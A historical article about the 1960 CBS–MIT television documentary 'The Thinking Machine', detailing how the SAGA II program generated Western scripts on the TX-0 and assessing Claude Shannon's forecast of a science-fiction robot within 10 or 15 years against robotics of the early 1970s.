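# "The Thinking Machine": the CBS and MIT television film of 1960 and its forecasts of machine intelligence

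## What the film was and what it showed

"The Thinking Machine" is an hour-long American television documentary about whether computers can think. CBS News made it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and CBS broadcast it on 26 October 1960 as the first film in a science series called *Tomorrow*. In it, the actor David Wayne visits MIT and puts the question to the engineer Jerome Wiesner, who answers mostly with demonstrations. Computers learn letters, play checkers and write a short Western, which actors then perform. Other scientists also answer the question, and they disagree. People now remember the film largely for a forecast by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that something close to the robot of science fiction would come out of the laboratory within 10 or 15 years.

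Few viewers would have used a digital computer, an electronic machine that stores numbers and instructions and carries out the instructions one after another. In an MIT radio interview from just before 1960, preserved as Unlocking the Airwaves' *Century of science The paperwork revolution*, the speaker said the frontier of computing had moved between 1955 and 1960 from scientific problems to payrolls, filing and bookkeeping. The public knew about computers partly from television. UNIVAC, an early commercial machine, had helped analyze the election-night returns in 1952, and Lint Trap of History's *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025) recounts how much the audience enjoyed it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" was even newer, coined by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about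 the risks of AI* (2024).

### Makers, sponsor and date

The executive producer was Thomas H. Wolf of CBS, and the sponsor was American Machine & Foundry, a manufacturer of production machinery and automatic bowling equipment. Sponsor's *AMF airs its diversity on web tv* (1960) gives the advertising agency's account of why the company paid for a science series. The company wanted the public to know how many different things it made, and it particularly wanted to reach "thought-leaders", meaning educated, influential and well-to-do people. A series about the future also suited its wish to appear forward-looking. The commercials covered heavy machinery, leisure goods and research, with very little direct selling. The film runs 53 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the catalog entry for MIT Museum's *The Thinking Machine*, which leaves nearly seven minutes of the hour for commercials and station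 business.

The sponsor, American Machine & Foundry Company, used the scientists' disagreement to promote the film, not the prospect of imminent robots. Its press release, *Can Machines Really Think?*, described scientists who agreed that there was "no black magic" in computers but who "split into divergent camps" on the question in the title. The release quoted a firm believer and a firm doubter at similar length.

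MIT had its own reason to take part: it would turn 100 in 1961, and it still describes the series as a CBS production for the centennial. The film is often dated 1961 for that reason, but it was broadcast a few months earlier, in 1960. A few listings give 1962, which the centennial doesn't explain.

The Computer History Museum's catalog entry for *The Thinking Machine, from the "Tomorrow" documentary series* contains another error, listing Wiesner as MIT's president, an office he did not take until 1971. In October 1960 he was director of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, and three months later he became President Kennedy's science adviser. Shannon was Donner Professor of Science at MIT. Patrick Wall, the doubter in the press release, was an associate professor of biology, and Oliver Selfridge, the believer, worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Douglas Ross, who explains the Western,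 was 30 and ran the Computer Applications Group in the Electronic Systems Laboratory.

MIT's list of speakers also includes four people from a range of fields. Arthur Samuel was an engineer who had taught a computer to play checkers. Jerome Lettvin studied the nerves of frogs, Ronald Melzack was a psychologist, and Bärbel Inhelder, a colleague of Jean Piaget in Geneva, studied how children reason.

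### The hour in order

Wayne opens by telling viewers that the digital computer may be "of even greater importance than the atomic bomb", according to the word-for-word transcript that accompanies MIT's *CBS's Tomorrow—"The Thinking Machine" (Excerpt)*. He then asks whether machines can really think and adds that even the scientists argue about it. Two unnamed scientists immediately give opposing views. One will not agree that machines think until he sees one produce "genuinely new things". The other confidently expects the robot within 10 or 15 years.

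The second speaker is Shannon, since the sentence is nearly identical to one in his closing speech. The first is probably Wall, who asks the same question about novelty in the press release. American Machine & Foundry had announced that Shannon would open the film, but in the broadcast the doubter speaks before him.

Video Highlight's *The History of Artificial Intelligence* outlines the rest of the hour. It is a machine-made summary of a compilation video that starts with this film. It gets names wrong (Lettvin becomes "Levin", and it attributes Shannon's closing speech to a "Dr. Weizenbaum"), so it is more reliable on the order of the segments than on who is speaking.

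After the opening, the film gives a short history of the thinking machine as a dream and a nightmare, illustrated with scenes from old films. Until recently, the idea had belonged mostly to novelists and Hollywood. The film then turns to the laboratory and to learning. Children learn their letters by copying, and get them wrong before they get them right. A computer goes through something similar on screen. When someone shows it a letter, it compares the letter with those it has been shown before and offers an identification. It has some difficulty with a W, but it succeeds more often as it gathers more examples of each letter. *Tomorrow the thinking machine*, from the film archive ACMI, describes a computer that "seems to learn as a child learns", and "seems" is a fair word. The child and the machine both improve with examples, but according to the film nobody fully understands how the child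 does it, so it is hard to compare them in more detail.

The film next presents a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. In its usual form, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The film invites viewers to try it at home. A woman named Barbara works through it while a "Professor Simon" records her steps. He is presumably Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving and wrote programs to imitate it. A computer then finds the same solution as Barbara. The segment was meant to show how researchers could compare a person's reasoning with a program's, step by step. Reaching the same solution is by itself weak evidence that they reasoned alike, because the rules allow so few moves at each crossing that very different methods will follow much the same path. Wiesner gives a modest explanation of the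 machine, saying that it first tries whatever its programmers have marked as likely or reasonable.

Then a man plays checkers against a computer and loses. Some later accounts mistakenly call the game chess. Video Highlight describes checkers and names Samuel as the programmer, ACMI lists draughts (the British name for the same game), and Shannon mentions checkers in his closing speech. Other films with nearly the same title do show chess, which may explain the confusion. In a 1968 Bell System film called *The Thinking Machine*, cataloged by Periscope Film, an MIT computer plays chess against a man. The Computer History Museum's *Horizons of Science*, subtitled "Thinking Machines", features both Shannon and a chess-playing IBM 704.

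Wiesner next explains that a computer's simple parts combine into circuits for adding and multiplying, and that a program lays out the steps. The film then compares the computer with the brain. Both use electrical signals, but neurophysiologists see more differences than similarities, and the film warns that it is dangerous to assume the nervous system works like a computer.

The film then spends a long stretch on animals and children, which bears on whether machines can think. People often deny that machines think on the grounds that they only follow rules somebody has put into them, so Wayne and Wiesner discuss how much is already in place in a living creature before it learns anything. They say "programming" can come from heredity or from experience, and they call the hereditary kind "instinct".

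The film's first evidence is an experiment in which researchers raised ducks in isolation, so that they could not learn from other ducks, and tested whether they could tell a goose from a hawk. The experiment is probably Melzack's, given the list of speakers. The film concludes that animals start life with more built-in information than scientists had suspected.

Lettvin's experiment with frogs supports the same point in more detail. He places a target in front of a frog's eye and uses a magnet to slide a small metal disc across it while he records from a single nerve fiber. He moves the disc about until he finds the spot where movement makes that fiber respond. Some other fibers respond to sharp edges, and another group, which the film calls a bug detector, responds to small moving objects. The eye therefore sends the brain a few signals about things that matter to the frog's survival, rather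 than a picture for the brain to sort out, which would explain why a frog ignores dead flies. Lettvin also suggests, more speculatively, that people too have information built into their nervous systems from the start. The film acknowledges that not all scientists accepted his theories.

The segment with children, presumably Inhelder's, shifts the subject from what is built in to built-in errors. Young children judge by eye alone and hold firm ideas about the world, some of which are mistaken and get corrected as they grow. Adults are no less prone to error. Wayne looks at an illusion in which whatever is longer looks closer, and then at a tube that seems to bend back on itself as it passes a window. Wiesner tells him that the tube seemed to bend because he had assumed it was rubber, and that if he assumes it is steel, it will appear to cut through the window instead. The film's moral is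 that "believing is seeing". The details of the demonstration match the Ames window, a trapezoid that turns steadily in one direction but appears to swing back and forth.

Wiesner then ties the segment to Wayne's question by saying that he was born with certain rules built in, just as a machine has rules that people built in. This weakens the objection that machines merely follow rules, but it does not show that they think, since most people would not call a duck's fear of a hawk thought either. Wayne reasonably goes on to ask whether a computer can do anything original. Wiesner replies with the Western, which a program at MIT had composed on the TX-0. Garcia (2017), in *Early Frontiers for Computer Creativity*, describes the TX-0 as one of the earliest transistor computers, with more ways for a user to interact with it than any earlier machine. Garcia thinks the Western was included to make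 programming intelligible to people with no technical knowledge, and so to make computers less frightening.

After the play, the film shows two pieces of brain research that use computers to study thought, without claiming that the computers think. In one, a subject wearing electrodes listens to a rapid series of clicks, and the recording of the brain's signals shows peaks and valleys that correspond to the clicks. Doctors were beginning to use the technique to detect deafness in children. In the other, Belmont Farley of Lincoln Laboratory studies how signals travel through a network of nerve cells by simulating a network on the TX-2, a much larger computer than the TX-0, and watching a wave of activity move through it. The TX-2 had about 2.5 million memory units, which was, according to the film, a tiny fraction of the number of elements in a human brain.

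The film then returns to its scientists for their verdicts. Wall remains unconvinced, and Selfridge is sure that machines can and will think. The film also covers the "Second Industrial Revolution", an idea of the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which machines assist the mind as earlier ones had assisted muscle. Shannon describes the learning machine he hopes for and repeats his forecast. The last thought, probably Wiesner's, is that computers pose the same kind of problem as other products of technology and will take wisdom to manage.

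### Reception and later circulation

The advance notices treated the film as a joke about television. Val Adams of the New York Times suggested in a column of 2 October 1960 that the TX-0 might become the computer equivalent of Zane Grey, the popular author of Westerns. He also reported Wayne's threat to break the machine's back if it ever learned to act. Time remarked that viewers of the new season might suspect the machine was already at work. Frederick Guidry made a similar joke in the *Christian Science Monitor* a week before the broadcast, in a preview that Lint Trap of History quotes.

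The broadcast drew an average of 24.6 percent of the audience across 24 markets and came second among the three networks. Sponsor magazine reported that this share was better than anyone had expected. More than two-thirds of the audience was 40 or older, and 28 percent came from households with incomes of $8,000 or more, the magazine's top bracket. These were the viewers that the film's sponsor, American Machine & Foundry, wanted. The company also sponsored the next film in the series, "Big City – 1980", which drew a 30 percent share. Ross Reports (1960), a trade index, lists that film for 21 November.

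The film has since circulated mostly online and mostly in excerpts. In 2016, Boing Boing's *Claude Shannon, Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge in a 1960s AI documentary* included a short excerpt. The post described it as a set of clips from various interviews of the 1960s, so a reader could not tell that the speakers had taken part in one argument on one evening. It also omitted Wall's name. A magazine editor posting on the technology site Slashdot as harrymcc (2019) pointed readers to the film on YouTube in *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem*. He wrote that critics had liked the film in 1960 and that people had then mostly forgotten it, but he quoted no reviews. One reader replied that AI "is always five years away" and that the people of 1960 had made that clear, though Shannon's figure was two or three times as long and Wall had offered no date.

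Some short versions of the film keep the doubters. MIT's own excerpt, like the broadcast, shows the skeptic before Shannon. Problems are more common when someone splices the film with other material. For example, the Computer History Museum's 17-minute reel, *The Thinking Machine, from the "Tomorrow" documentary series (outtakes)*, combines leftover footage with Edward R. Murrow's profile of Whirlwind, an earlier MIT computer, and a clip of the robot from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*.

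The compilation that Video Highlight summarizes runs on from the 1960 film into several later ones without a clear break. One of these appears to be an episode of the series *The Machine That Changed the World*, which is also called "The Thinking Machine". That episode is usually dated 1992, although Plex lists it for 7 December 1991. It is a separate production, a history of artificial intelligence that includes interviews with Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and others. The episode describes the search for a thinking machine as much harder than anyone had dreamed.

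The two films have nonetheless been mixed up. The summary of the later episode describes Dreyfus, a famous critic of artificial intelligence, as "convinced that machines could think" and as expecting no difficulty in telling humans from robots. Selfridge used almost the same words in 1960. Most likely, the later episode reused his clip and the summarizing software attributed it to Dreyfus.

The Western is the segment that works best on its own. The Computer History Museum in California, which holds copies of the film, has shown the segment in its online screening room under the title *Generative AI: 1960's-Style*, presenting it as a forerunner of the systems that now write poems and novels.

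## How a computer wrote a Western

The Western began when Thomas Wolf, the film's executive producer, asked Douglas Ross whether a computer could write one. Ross immediately said yes, according to a press release from the American Machine & Foundry Company. Ross remembered it a little differently at a 1983 reunion of TX-0 users, which The Computer Museum (1984) wrote up in its quarterly report. He said someone at CBS had told him that Westerns were "so cut and dried" that he could surely program one, and had talked him into it.

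Ross wrote the program, SAGA II, with Harrison "Dit" Morse. It printed stage directions for a two-actor pantomime in which a robber hides in a shack with stolen money, a sheriff catches up with him, and they shoot at each other. The directions are very literal. The robber has to "go to door, open door, go thru door, close door."

In the press release, Ross gave three aims. He wanted to show that "intelligent behavior is rule-obeying behavior", so a program without suitable rules will behave unintelligently. He also wanted to show that a computer could perform "supposedly creative tasks", and to persuade people that there was "no black magic" in computers, because a layman who could follow the problem could also get a reasonable idea of how someone had programmed it. A Western suited this last aim, since viewers in 1960 already knew what was supposed to happen. Garcia points out that producing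 directions actors could follow was harder than producing the story. A screenwriter assumes that a gun in the robber's holster enters the room with him, but Ross and Morse had to put that into the program.

The work took about six weeks. Ross described a month of planning and two weeks of cleaning up the program. Morse remembered delivering six skits in six weeks to a deadline CBS refused to move.

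### The machine and the size of the program

Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory had built the TX-0 to test transistor circuits and part of the memory for the larger TX-2. It moved to the MIT campus in 1958. Users signed up for time, had the machine to themselves, and typed commands on a Flexowriter, an electric typewriter that could also read and punch paper tape. Ross already had a popular demonstration on the TX-0, in which a mouse searched a maze for cheese or, if the user preferred, martinis.

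Sources disagree about the size of the TX-0's memory. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 26th* gives 4,096 words, each holding one number or one instruction. That was correct in 1958, but *TX 0 History* (McKenzie, 1974), written by the engineer who looked after the machine, records that its staff doubled the memory to 8,192 words in 1959, so SAGA II had the larger size available. At 18 bits a word, that is about 18 kilobytes. Garcia's figure of 32 kilobytes matches neither size.

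The often-repeated figure of 13,000 lines of code is also confusing, and nobody seems to have explained what it counts. It comes from Morse, who told the reunion that the code was "macro generated". A macro is a short name that a programmer defines once for a sequence of instructions, and another program writes out the whole sequence wherever the name appears. Ross and Morse therefore probably typed far fewer than 13,000 lines. The figure can't be a count of instructions in memory at one time either, because 8,192 words would not have held them, even without the weights and the text of the stage directions.

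### How SAGA II chose what happened next

The best account of the program is Morse's memorandum to Ross of 19 October 1960, a set of operating notes for someone at the typewriter. Morse promised a full technical description later. In *Curating Simulated Storyworlds* (2018), a dissertation on programs that generate stories by simulating a small world, James Ryan calls the memorandum the only report on the project by its authors.

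Each script opens by listing where the objects are: the robber's gun, the money, a glass, a bottle of whiskey, the two holsters and the sheriff's gun. Ross and Morse fixed the beginning and the ending. The robber always comes in and puts down the money, and whichever man survives, if either does, always walks out with it and closes the door.

Between those two points, the program decides what happens through switches, where it chooses at random between several branches, such as waiting or advancing. The probability of each branch depends on 16 state variables, which are numbers that describe the situation. Two record whether each man sees the other. Others record whether a man is wounded, indoors or down to his last bullet, whether the robber is aiming, whether the door is open and whether the glass is full. Most equal 10 if the condition is true and 0 if false, but the two for sight equal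 10 or −10.

To choose a branch, the program first calculates a weight for each one:

weight = a0 + (a1 × b1) + (a2 × b2) + … + (a16 × b16)

The b's are the 16 state variables, and the a's are numbers that Ross and Morse chose for that branch. The first, a0, is a starting weight that applies whatever the situation. Each of the others determines how strongly one state variable raises or lowers the weight. If the weight comes out negative, the program replaces it with zero. It then turns the weights into probabilities by scaling them to add up to one, and uses a random number to pick a branch. It repeats the calculation every time it reaches a switch, because the situation may have changed.

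Morse's example is switch 26, which decides what happens when the sheriff fires. Its three branches are a hit, a nick (a slight wound) and a miss, with starting weights of 10, 60 and 110. The miss branch also has an a-value of −10 for the state variable that records whether the sheriff sees the robber. When he does, the variable is 10, so the program subtracts 100 from the weight of a miss. The weights are then 10, 60 and 10, so the sheriff hits one time in eight, nicks the robber six times in eight and misses one time in eight.

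If the robber has already nicked the sheriff, the state variable for that wound changes from 0 to 10. Its a-value is 1 in the nick branch and 3 in the miss branch, so the weights of those branches rise by 10 and 30. A wounded sheriff is nearly three times as likely to miss. Morse also showed how to make the sheriff a better or worse shot by changing only the starting weights.

| The sheriff fires, seeing the robber | Weights: hit, nick, miss | Hit | Nick | Miss |
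|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | 10, 60, 10 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Already nicked | 10, 70, 40 | 8% | 58% | 33% |
| Unhurt, reset as a good shot | 60, 10, 10 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Unhurt, reset as a bad shot | 10, 10, 60 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

(Users typed the a-values in octal, or base 8, but the percentages in the table come out the same either way.)

Switch 26 also has a term for the sheriff's last bullet, which raises the weight of a hit so much that he hits about four times in five. The term follows the convention of Westerns, where the last bullet usually hits, even though a real sheriff's last shot is no more accurate than his first.

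Ross and Morse used the same method for the characters' decisions. One switch on their flow chart, apparently the sheriff's, determines whether he waits, tries to shoot or advances. When neither the sheriff nor the robber sees the other, the weights are 20, 10 and 0, so the sheriff waits two times out of three. If he sees the robber but the robber hasn't seen him, the weights become 0, 110 and 20, and he usually tries to shoot. Once each man sees the other, the weights are 0, 110 and 220, so he is twice as likely to advance as to try to shoot.

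A user could type in new a-values and run the play again, for example to give the sheriff more courage or make the robber shoot well when drunk. The user could also change how long the sheriff took to arrive. Each run started from a number in the program's random number generator, and the same number with the same a-values would reproduce the same play.

### Hands, whiskey and the inebriation factor

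Much of the program's work was keeping track of which hand held what. Ryan traces the steps a robber takes to drink from the glass when he starts in the corner with a gun in his right hand. He has to walk to the table, move the gun to his left hand, pick up the glass with his right and put the gun down. Then he moves the glass to his left hand, picks up the bottle, pours, puts the bottle down, moves the glass back to his right hand and drinks. Ryan thinks this was too much detail for what it added to the stories, and that the effort could have gone into something with more narrative interest.

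He also gives the best argument for the other side, that a gunfight depends on how quickly a man can get hold of his gun. The scripts support this. In all three full printouts filed with Morse's memorandum, the robber is holding the whiskey bottle when he first sees the sheriff, and he has to put it down before he can reach for his gun.

The whiskey also affected the robber's judgment. One of the 16 state variables, the inebriation factor, starts at zero and rises by 10 with each drink from the glass and by 20 with each drink from the bottle. As it rises, the robber becomes more likely to choose foolish actions over sensible ones. Ross said that a robber who had drunk several glasses would often aim three times before firing, and might not finish what he had started. According to the press release, the sheriff's drinks counted too, but in Morse's list of state variables only the robber's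 do.

Ross could have set the weights so that the characters always acted sensibly. He decided against it because he believed people are free to act unintelligently even when they know better, and he wanted the program to break its rules "in a natural way". The inebriation factor was a simple way to do this, since it added only one number to a formula the program already used. Ryan considers this factor far more interesting than all the program's handling of objects.

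Most of the other state variables never go above 10, but the inebriation factor has no stated upper limit. Drinking also made further drinking more likely, according to Ryan, so some robbers fell into a stupor before the sheriff arrived. In one of the printouts, the robber kills the sheriff and then has nine more drinks, seven of them straight from the bottle. By then his inebriation factor would be about 170, enough to outweigh almost anything else in the formula. He repeatedly picks up the money and puts it down again before he gets to the door. In another experiment, Ross and Morse increased the urge to drink, and the robber and the sheriff spent the scene competing for the bottle instead of shooting.

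### The runs and the three filmed versions

The TX-0 took about two minutes to produce a Western of three or four pages. By 2 October, according to Val Adams's column in the New York Times, it had run the shoot-out fifty times without typing the same script twice. The sheriff killed the robber in about three runs out of four, and in some runs the two men killed each other. Ross attributed the sheriff's advantage to drink, since the weights for the two men's marksmanship were otherwise identical.

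Fifty runs are enough to show that the sheriff had an advantage, but too few to measure it closely. His true win rate could have been anywhere from about 60 to 85 percent. The robber wins in all three printouts filed with the memorandum. If he won only a quarter of the time, three wins in three runs would happen by chance about once in 64 tries, so somebody probably kept those printouts because they were unusual, or ran them with different weights.

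A man who has been shot can still take several actions before he dies, which is presumably how the sheriff and the robber could kill each other. In the script that Adams printed, the sheriff shoots the robber ("Aim. Fire. Robber hit. Blow out barrel.") and puts his gun away. The robber's directions then continue: "Fire. Missed. Drop gun. Go to table. Robber dies." In one of the printouts, the dying sheriff fires and misses, holsters his gun, takes the glass out of the robber's hand, has a drink, and dies while pouring another.

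CBS filmed three versions, with Jack Gilford as the robber. The sheriff wins the first and the robber wins the second. In the third, the logic fails, and the sheriff puts his gun in the robber's holster and keeps drinking from the bottle while the robber spins the cylinder of his revolver over and over. The Computer History Museum attributes the endless loop to the gun in the wrong holster. Ross mentioned both the loop and the misplaced gun but did not say that one caused the other. He called the third version "an actual error run" and said that the program printed a line of script for each action even when something had gone wrong.

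People later asked Morse whether he had rigged this version. He said that the CBS staff happened to be in the room when the program got into the loop, and that they grabbed the printout at once because "they knew it was theater".

This affects how much credit the computer deserves for the Western. Garcia notes that the first version filmed was number 38, so there were plenty of others to choose from. Ryan adds that CBS staff turned the raw printouts into shooting scripts. He admires this and treats the selection and staging as essential to the work. But it also means that viewers saw three runs picked by television professionals, with actors to make sense of them, rather than typical output.

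### What the Western showed

Ross did best with his third aim. A viewer who understood dice could understand SAGA II, and the drunken robber made the idea of a changing probability easy to remember. The faulty version also supports his first aim, since the characters look stupid as soon as the rules for handling objects fail. That is evidence that sensible behavior requires rules of some kind, but it doesn't support the more controversial part of Ross's slogan, that intelligence is nothing more than following rules.

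The claim about creativity is weaker. The press release claimed "a note of originality" for the robber's victory, but Ross and Morse had given the robber a gun, a chance of hitting the sheriff and an ending to perform if he survived. The fifty different scripts don't prove much either, because each play involved so many random choices that an exact repeat would have been very surprising. The program did produce combinations that Ross and Morse had not planned, such as the dying sheriff's last drink, and those are funny partly because nobody would have written them. But every object, action, rule and weight came from Ross and Morse. The skeptic at the start of the film, who wanted a machine to produce something "really new", had no reason to be satisfied, and Ross himself dismissed the idea of an electronic Euripides.

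SAGA II has a better claim to historical importance. Ryan calls it the earliest story generator of any kind that he knows of. For decades, scholars had given that place to a program from the early 1970s that Sheldon Klein and his students used to generate murder mysteries. The "II" in SAGA II's name could mean that there was an earlier SAGA, which nobody has found. The history is still changing, and *Off the Beaten Plot*, by Montfort and Kusnick, discusses further story generators that "have eluded notice entirely".

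The language models of 2025 and 2026 also choose at random between weighted options, but the options are short pieces of text, and the weights come from training on vast amounts of writing rather than from two programmers using a flow chart. In *Story generation then and now*, Marie-Laure Ryan compares such models with older rule-based programs such as TALE-SPIN, which, like SAGA II, tracked the state of its imaginary world throughout the story. A language model normally has no separate list of who is holding the gun, and its only record is the text so far.

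In 2015, the programmer Liza Daly wrote a tribute called SAGA III for National Novel Generation Month, an annual event for people who write programs that write novels. Daly explains in *Recreating the first computer-generated screenplay* (2015) that she wanted her scripts to look like the originals but did not try to reproduce how the original program worked. At each step of her Python program, the two characters "roll for initiative", as in a role-playing game, and the winner takes the next action in his queue or picks a new one from a weighted list. The scripts look very similar to the originals, but some of the rules behind them are reversed. Daly's robber shoots better when he is drunk, and her sheriff shoots better when he is wounded.

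## Claude Shannon's forecast of a robot within 10 or 15 years

According to the transcript from the MIT Museum, Shannon said in a single sentence that he confidently expected something to emerge from the laboratories "within a matter of 10 or 15 years" that was "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". The film was broadcast in October 1960, which put his deadline between October 1970 and October 1975.

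In his closing speech, which American Machine & Foundry Company printed in its press release, Shannon also described the machine he wanted, "a more general computing system" that could learn by experience and reason both inductively and deductively. It would probably have three parts. Sense organs like the eye or ear would let it notice events around it. A large, flexible computer would learn from experience, form concepts and do logic. Output devices like the human hand would let it act on its conclusions. He said that work on all three was going on at once and progressing rapidly.

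### How much "not too far" commits him to

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and reported that people had often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge. Shannon's sentence has this problem because "not too far" could cover almost any distance. The press release gives the closing version as "not too far short from", which leaves a little more room for a machine that falls below the robots in the movies. He also predicted only that "something" would emerge from a laboratory, so a single working prototype would fulfill the forecast. He didn't say that it would equal a person or that anyone could buy one.

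Still, the phrase has to exclude some machines. Viewers in 1960 might have thought of Robby, the robot in the 1956 movie *Forbidden Planet*, who keeps house, drives and holds conversations. Unlike a factory machine, Robby can do whatever someone asks him to do, and Shannon specified the same ability. A fair test of the forecast is therefore whether, by 1975, any laboratory had connected the three parts into a machine that could learn tasks its builders had not prepared it for.

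### What Shannon was extrapolating from

Shannon said that machines had translated languages "to a certain extent", proved theorems, and played checkers, sometimes better than their designers. He immediately added that these projects were "aimed at specific mental tasks", so he distinguished playing checkers well from general intelligence. If he made a mistake, it was about how long it would take to get from one to the other.

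Checkers was his best example, because Arthur Samuel's program really did learn. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of possible choices in a game at about 10 to the 40th power, far too many for a computer to check. Samuel instead had the program look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached:

score = (w1 × f1) + (w2 × f2) + …

The f's are features of the position, such as which side has more pieces or more freedom to move, and the w's are weights for how much each feature matters. SAGA II used a similar sum to choose its next action, but Ross and Morse set its weights by hand, while Samuel's program adjusted its own.

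The program adjusted its weights by comparing two scores for the same position. One came directly from the formula, and the other came from looking ahead to the position the game would reach if both players chose their best moves, and scoring that. The second score is usually more reliable, so the program treated any difference as a sign that its weights were off. It tracked which features tended to point in the right direction and gave those more weight. One copy of the program learned this way while playing against a copy with fixed weights. When the learning copy proved better, its opponent took over its weights.

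The program also stored positions with their scores. When it reached one of them again while looking ahead, it could use the stored score, which already reflected an earlier search, and so in effect search further ahead. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than he did.

But Samuel had written the list of features. The program could choose among them and weigh them but could not come up with new ones, so it did not form concepts in the sense that Shannon's specification required. Samuel told Burck that the machine beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and that its analysis was "detailed but unimaginative".

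Machine translation was doing much worse. In a 1954 demonstration, Georgetown University and IBM had translated some sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. By 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach because a translator needs to know about the world. In "the box was in the pen", for example, a reader knows that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so the pen must be an enclosure. In 1966 an official American committee concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then canceled all its funding for translation projects, according to a standard textbook cited in Muehlhauser (2016), an earlier study of past AI forecasts.

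Theorem proving had gone better, though only within a small area. The Logic Theory Program, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw introduced in 1956, found proofs for some of the theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. At least one of its proofs was shorter than the original. The theorems were elementary ones in logic that people had already proved, and their notation suited a computer well.

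### The robots of 1970 to 1975

The hand was the first part to be built. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, one of Shannon's doctoral students, finished a mechanical hand controlled by the TX-0, the computer that had written the Western. It found blocks by touch and could put them in a box. Shannon therefore had good reason to think work on the third part was under way.

Sight turned out to be harder than people expected. In 1966 researchers at MIT set up a Summer Vision Project, hoping to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, counts it among the field's first efforts to represent visual information in a computer. By the end of 1970, MIT had a system that used a camera to view a simple structure of blocks and an arm to build a copy from spare ones. It needed plain blocks with clean edges and could do little outside that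 setting.

Stanford's hand-eye project solved a puzzle with four colored cubes in the early 1970s, and by 1973 its arm could assemble the water pump of a Model T Ford, using touch and vision to correct small errors. The handling was impressive, but researchers had worked out and programmed the assembly procedure beforehand, so this was another example of a machine doing a specific task.

Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972, came closest to the middle part of the specification. It was a wheeled cabinet with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a large computer in another room controlled it by radio. Given a goal such as moving a box to another room, it planned a series of steps, carried them out and made a new plan if something went wrong. It could also learn from experience in a real but narrow way, by storing a successful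 plan in a general form and reusing it with different boxes and rooms. But Shakey had no hand and could only push things, and it operated in rooms that the researchers had prepared with large, simple shapes its camera could make out.

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published disputed claims that could have led readers to conclude that Shannon's robot had arrived on schedule. Darrach (1970) presented Shakey as the first electronic person and wrote that, with the right equipment, it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. He quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying this. Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bertram Raphael of SRI said that his group had never demonstrated anything for him. Muehlhauser contrasts Darrach's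 claims with the historian Daniel Crevier's verdict that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

The machine that looked most like the robots in the movies was WABOT-1, which Ichiro Kato's group at Waseda University in Tokyo completed in 1973. It had two legs, two hands with touch sensors, and artificial eyes and ears, and it could hold simple conversations in Japanese. It could walk, judge the distance to an object, pick it up and carry it, though each step took about 45 seconds. The Waseda group compared its mental ability to that of a child of eighteen months, which seems very generous, since a child of that age learns new words and skills every day and WABOT-1 did not. If the forecast had been about outward form, WABOT-1 would have a good claim to fulfilling it two years before the later deadline.

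In the same year, the mathematician James Lighthill published a report on artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. He thought well of computers as tools for automation and for studying the brain, but he was much more critical of the attempt to join those two subjects through general-purpose robots. He thought this work had produced very little of what its supporters had promised. His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities grows so quickly with the size of a problem, in a "combinatorial explosion", that a method that works on a few blocks becomes useless in an ordinary room. The British government based its decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities on the report.

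The BBC then broadcast a debate in which Lighthill defended the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. His opponents, including John McCarthy, disputed it, but they had no such robot to show him. This was nearly 13 years after Shannon's forecast. Lighthill's pessimism was also closer to expert opinion than the debate might suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. (That is a higher bar than Shannon's, but his robot would have been a large step toward it.)

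Shannon's forecast failed by his own specification. By 1975 some machines had a rough version of the eye or the hand, and a few had both. None had a computer that could learn a new kind of task and form the concepts that task required.

### Why the general system took longer

Researchers in the 1950s had hoped that methods for one intellectual task would carry over to others. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*, writes that "this turned out not to be true". Newell and Simon's methods proved textbook theorems startlingly well, but the results were disappointing when the two men extended the methods to other problems in a program called the General Problem Solver. Later theorem provers were far more capable, and later chess programs beat grandmasters, but both used methods that had little to do with human thought or with each other. Progress on Shannon's three examples was therefore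 weaker evidence for a general system than he had supposed.

Shannon had also put the hardest problem, telling a machine how to form concepts and generalize as people do, in the middle of a list. Burck reported in 1964 that researchers had made relatively little progress on it and disagreed even about how much. Samuel thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than being intelligent in the same way oneself. If he was right, someone like Samuel would have to work out which features mattered for every new task.

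During the 1970s, much of the field responded by temporarily giving up on generality and building programs with expert knowledge of one subject, such as Dendral, which interpreted chemical data. Skinner considers these years immensely fruitful and thinks the doubters were unfair to them. She has a point about the science, but Dendral succeeded because its subject was narrow, so its success did not clearly bring Shannon's robot closer.

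The approach that eventually worked was closer to Samuel's, in which a program adjusted its own weights. But modern neural networks have billions of weights and also learn the features from enormous collections of text and images. No computer of 1975 could have stored such a network, let alone trained it.

### The three parts in 2026

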